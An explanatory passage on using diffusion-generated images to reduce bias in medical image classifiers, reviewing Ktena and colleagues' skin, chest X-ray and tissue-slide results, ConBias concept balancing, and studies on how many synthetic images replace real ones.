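Ktena and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tried to fill gaps without collecting anything new. They used a diffusion model, a generator that learns by adding random noise to real images and training a network to remove it. The trained network can start from pure noise and remove it little by little until a new image appears. Their method has three steps:

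1. Train the generator on real photographs from a remote dermatology service in Hawaii and California, along with each image's diagnosis and, in one version, the patient's sex, age or skin tone. The generator also learns from photographs taken in Australia and Colombia, without their diagnoses. A further model enlarges the small images it produces.
2. Request new images. Each diagnosis appears as often as in the real data, but each sex, age group or skin tone appears equally often.
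3. Train the classifier on a mixture of 25% real and 75% generated images, the proportions that worked best on held-out images.

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 real patients are men, and that the training mixture is 25% real images and 75% generated ones, half of which show men. Men would then appear in 0.25 × 1% + 0.75 × 50%, or about 38%, of the training examples. Oversampling could raise the share to 50%, but only by repeating images of the same 100 patients.

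The main skin experiment resembled this example. The researchers limited one sex to at most 100 training images and measured how many high-risk cases (melanoma and two other cancers) the classifier found. They ran similar experiments on chest X-rays and on tissue slides that may show spreading breast cancer. The percentages are relative, so a 27.3% gain would raise a detection rate of 40% to about 51%.

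| Task and measure | Gain on data like the training data | Gain on data from elsewhere | Change in the gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin: high-risk cases found | 27.3% | 63.5% | Sexes: 7.5 times smaller elsewhere |
| Chest X-rays: average AUC | Smaller than elsewhere | 5.2% | Sexes: 44.6% smaller elsewhere; races: 31.7% smaller on familiar data |
| Tissue slides: accuracy | Better than both baselines | 48.5% | Hospitals: 20 points smaller on familiar data |

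In the skin experiment, oversampling the real images of the rarer sex narrowed the gap slightly and improved accuracy only minimally, far less than the generated images did outside the original population.

The comparison favours the generated images. Their generator was trained on unlabelled photographs from Australia, where the 63.5% gain arose, while oversampling used only the original data. The sex that was rare in training was also the more common one in the Australian test, so any improvement for that group had a larger effect there. The chest X-ray experiment is a fairer test because its generator was trained on nothing from the outside source, and its gains were smaller but still clear. For the tissue slides, altering the colours of real images achieved most of the 48.5%, and adding generated images brought a further 3.2%.

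The large fairness gains also concern sex, not skin tone. When the researchers repeated the skin experiment with dark skin made artificially rare, generated images narrowed the gap or left it unchanged. They could test this only on patients from Hawaii and California, because the other two datasets had no skin-tone labels. These results don't show whether generated images would have closed the gap that DDI revealed.

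Ktena and colleagues suggest that generated images work by making the network represent different sources more alike. With generated images, they measured a distance between sources that was 18.6% smaller than with ordinary augmentation. A stronger form of random augmentation brought the sources even closer but did not help the classifier find more high-risk cases in Australia, so the smaller distance is a poor explanation of the gain from generated images.

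### How generation fails

A generator needs real examples of what it is meant to generate. *Beyond Objects* (2025) tested this on a dataset of aircraft types, using the same real images to adapt the generator and to train the classifier, along with 100 generated images per type. Accuracy was 25.18% with one real image per type and 80.53% with 16, so the generated images did not make up for the 15 missing real ones.

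The generator may also make images that don't fit their labels, just as language models may when they revise film reviews. Ktena and colleagues had dermatologists examine 488 generated images each, and they judged only half of them good enough for a diagnosis. Dermatologists' first diagnosis of the generated images matched the intended one 56% of the time. On real images of the same conditions, dermatologists agreed with their colleagues' combined diagnosis 54% of the time. The usable generated images were therefore about as recognisable as real ones.

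Generated images can also copy the original bias. A generator prompted only with "melanoma" will tend to produce the kind of melanoma image most common in its training data, which is on light skin. Ktena and colleagues warn that a biased generator could make a classifier more biased, but they did not test this. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, a review, cites evidence that image generators can under-represent darker skin or produce skin images unreliable for diagnosis.

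The closest experiment, in *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026), used everyday objects. It compared images from the same generators when given only an object's name and when given detailed captions. With only the name, some generators produced art-like pictures, and newer ones tended to centre the object against a blurred or plain background. Detailed captions made the images more varied and realistic, and classifiers trained on them did better. Ktena and colleagues used a similar remedy when they explicitly asked for the rare combination.

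Such habits also leave marks that a classifier could use to tell generated images from real ones. Suppose a collection has 1,000 photographs of dark skin, 10 of them melanomas, and a developer adds 200 generated melanomas. A classifier that relied only on the generator's marks would get 1,190 of the 1,200 images right but miss all 10 real melanomas. The marks would work like the coloured dots that signalled benign growths in the skin images used to study allocation. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* shows that the marks exist but does not test whether classifiers rely on them.

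Ktena and colleagues' method gives some protection because its generated images have the same mix of diagnoses as the real ones, so a classifier can learn little about the disease from the marks that generation leaves. A developer who generates only the missing cancers loses that protection and should also generate harmless growths on dark skin.

### Balancing concepts during generation

Requesting equal numbers of men and women works only if somebody has thought of sex as a possible shortcut. Chakraborty, Wang and colleagues, in *Visual Data Diagnosis and Debiasing with Concept Graphs*, describe a method called ConBias that finds the missing combinations by counting. It needs a list of the objects in each image, which can come from captions or outlines drawn by people. It then looks for every object, or set of objects, that appears with all the classes, and compares how often each class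 has it. The difference is the number of images to generate for the class that has fewer. For Waterbirds, some of the counts are:

| In the background | Landbirds | Waterbirds | Images to generate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree and forest | 855 | 17 | 838 waterbirds |
| Grass | 259 | 59 | 200 waterbirds |
| Ocean | 28 | 190 | 162 landbirds |
| Beach and ocean | 6 | 37 | 31 landbirds |

An off-the-shelf generator makes the new images by repainting only the background behind the bird in a real photograph, so the label stays correct and the generator does not need to be able to draw a particular species, such as a gadwall. On a test set with unfamiliar combinations, standard training got 44.9% right and random image alterations got 60.2%. ConBias beat these baselines on Waterbirds and did better than earlier methods on two other datasets. The number of possible combinations grows exponentially with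 the number of objects, so the researchers considered sets of at most four.

The method transfers imperfectly to skin. Repainting the skin around a growth would change the skin tone without changing the diagnosis, but the growth can also look different on dark skin. Daneshjou and colleagues note, for example, that redness is harder to capture on dark skin. Leaving a growth from light skin on a repainted dark background could teach a classifier to recognize an appearance that no patient has.

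Developers can also balance concepts without generating images. *Common Sense Bias Modeling for Classification Tasks* (Zhang, Fryer and colleagues, 2025) extracts concepts from image captions, has a person pick out the links that look spurious, and then samples existing images more or less often until the linked features are independent. Its example is a kite classifier that was right 97.9% of the time when people were in the picture and 94.7% when there were none. This method takes fewer resources than generating images, but it can only repeat combinations already in the data.

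### How many generated images replace a real one?

No fixed number of generated images replaces one real photograph, because the value of a generated image depends on what it adds. *The effects of using created synthetic images in computer vision training* (2025) comes closest to measuring a replacement rate. In two image tasks, training needed about 40% fewer real images, with 60 used for every 100 synthetic ones, and accuracy fell by 1.8% in one task and 2.8% in the other. Roughly, then, 100 synthetic images almost replaced 40 real ones.

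Ktena and colleagues got a far better result on tissue slides. With generated images, 1 to 10 labelled examples from each of two hospitals gave the accuracy that otherwise took 1,000. Their generator had also learned from 1.8 million unlabelled images from the training hospitals, so the method saved pathologists' time but still required collecting images.

Generated images can train a classifier better than real ones when the real ones look unlike those the classifier will face. *SynGallery* (2026) trained a painting-recognition system on either studio photographs or computer renderings of the same works hanging in a gallery, seen from several angles. The system scored 73.47 on a precision measure when trained on 12,403 renderings, and 67.18 when trained on the same number of studio photographs. With 24,490 renderings, it outscored a system trained on 397,000 real images, but was worse at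 rejecting photographs of other objects.

The choice of images matters as much as their number. *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice* (2025) generated new images only when the classifier stopped improving. This took 7.5 times fewer images than generating them all beforehand in one comparison, and 20 times fewer in another.

Studies disagree about when extra generated images stop helping. In *Understanding Trade offs When Conditioning Synthetic Data* (2025), results were still improving at ten generated images per real one. *Does Feasibility Matter?* (2025) tested one to five per real image on aircraft photographs. Images with changed backgrounds helped at every ratio, but those with changed colours or textures helped at first and then lowered accuracy as more were added. Darkening the skin in existing photographs also changes colour, so it might lower accuracy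 in the same way.

None of these studies measured how many generated images of a disease on dark skin it takes to help a classifier as much as one photograph of a real patient. That number probably rises as the group gets rarer, because all the generated images then depend on photographs of the same few people.
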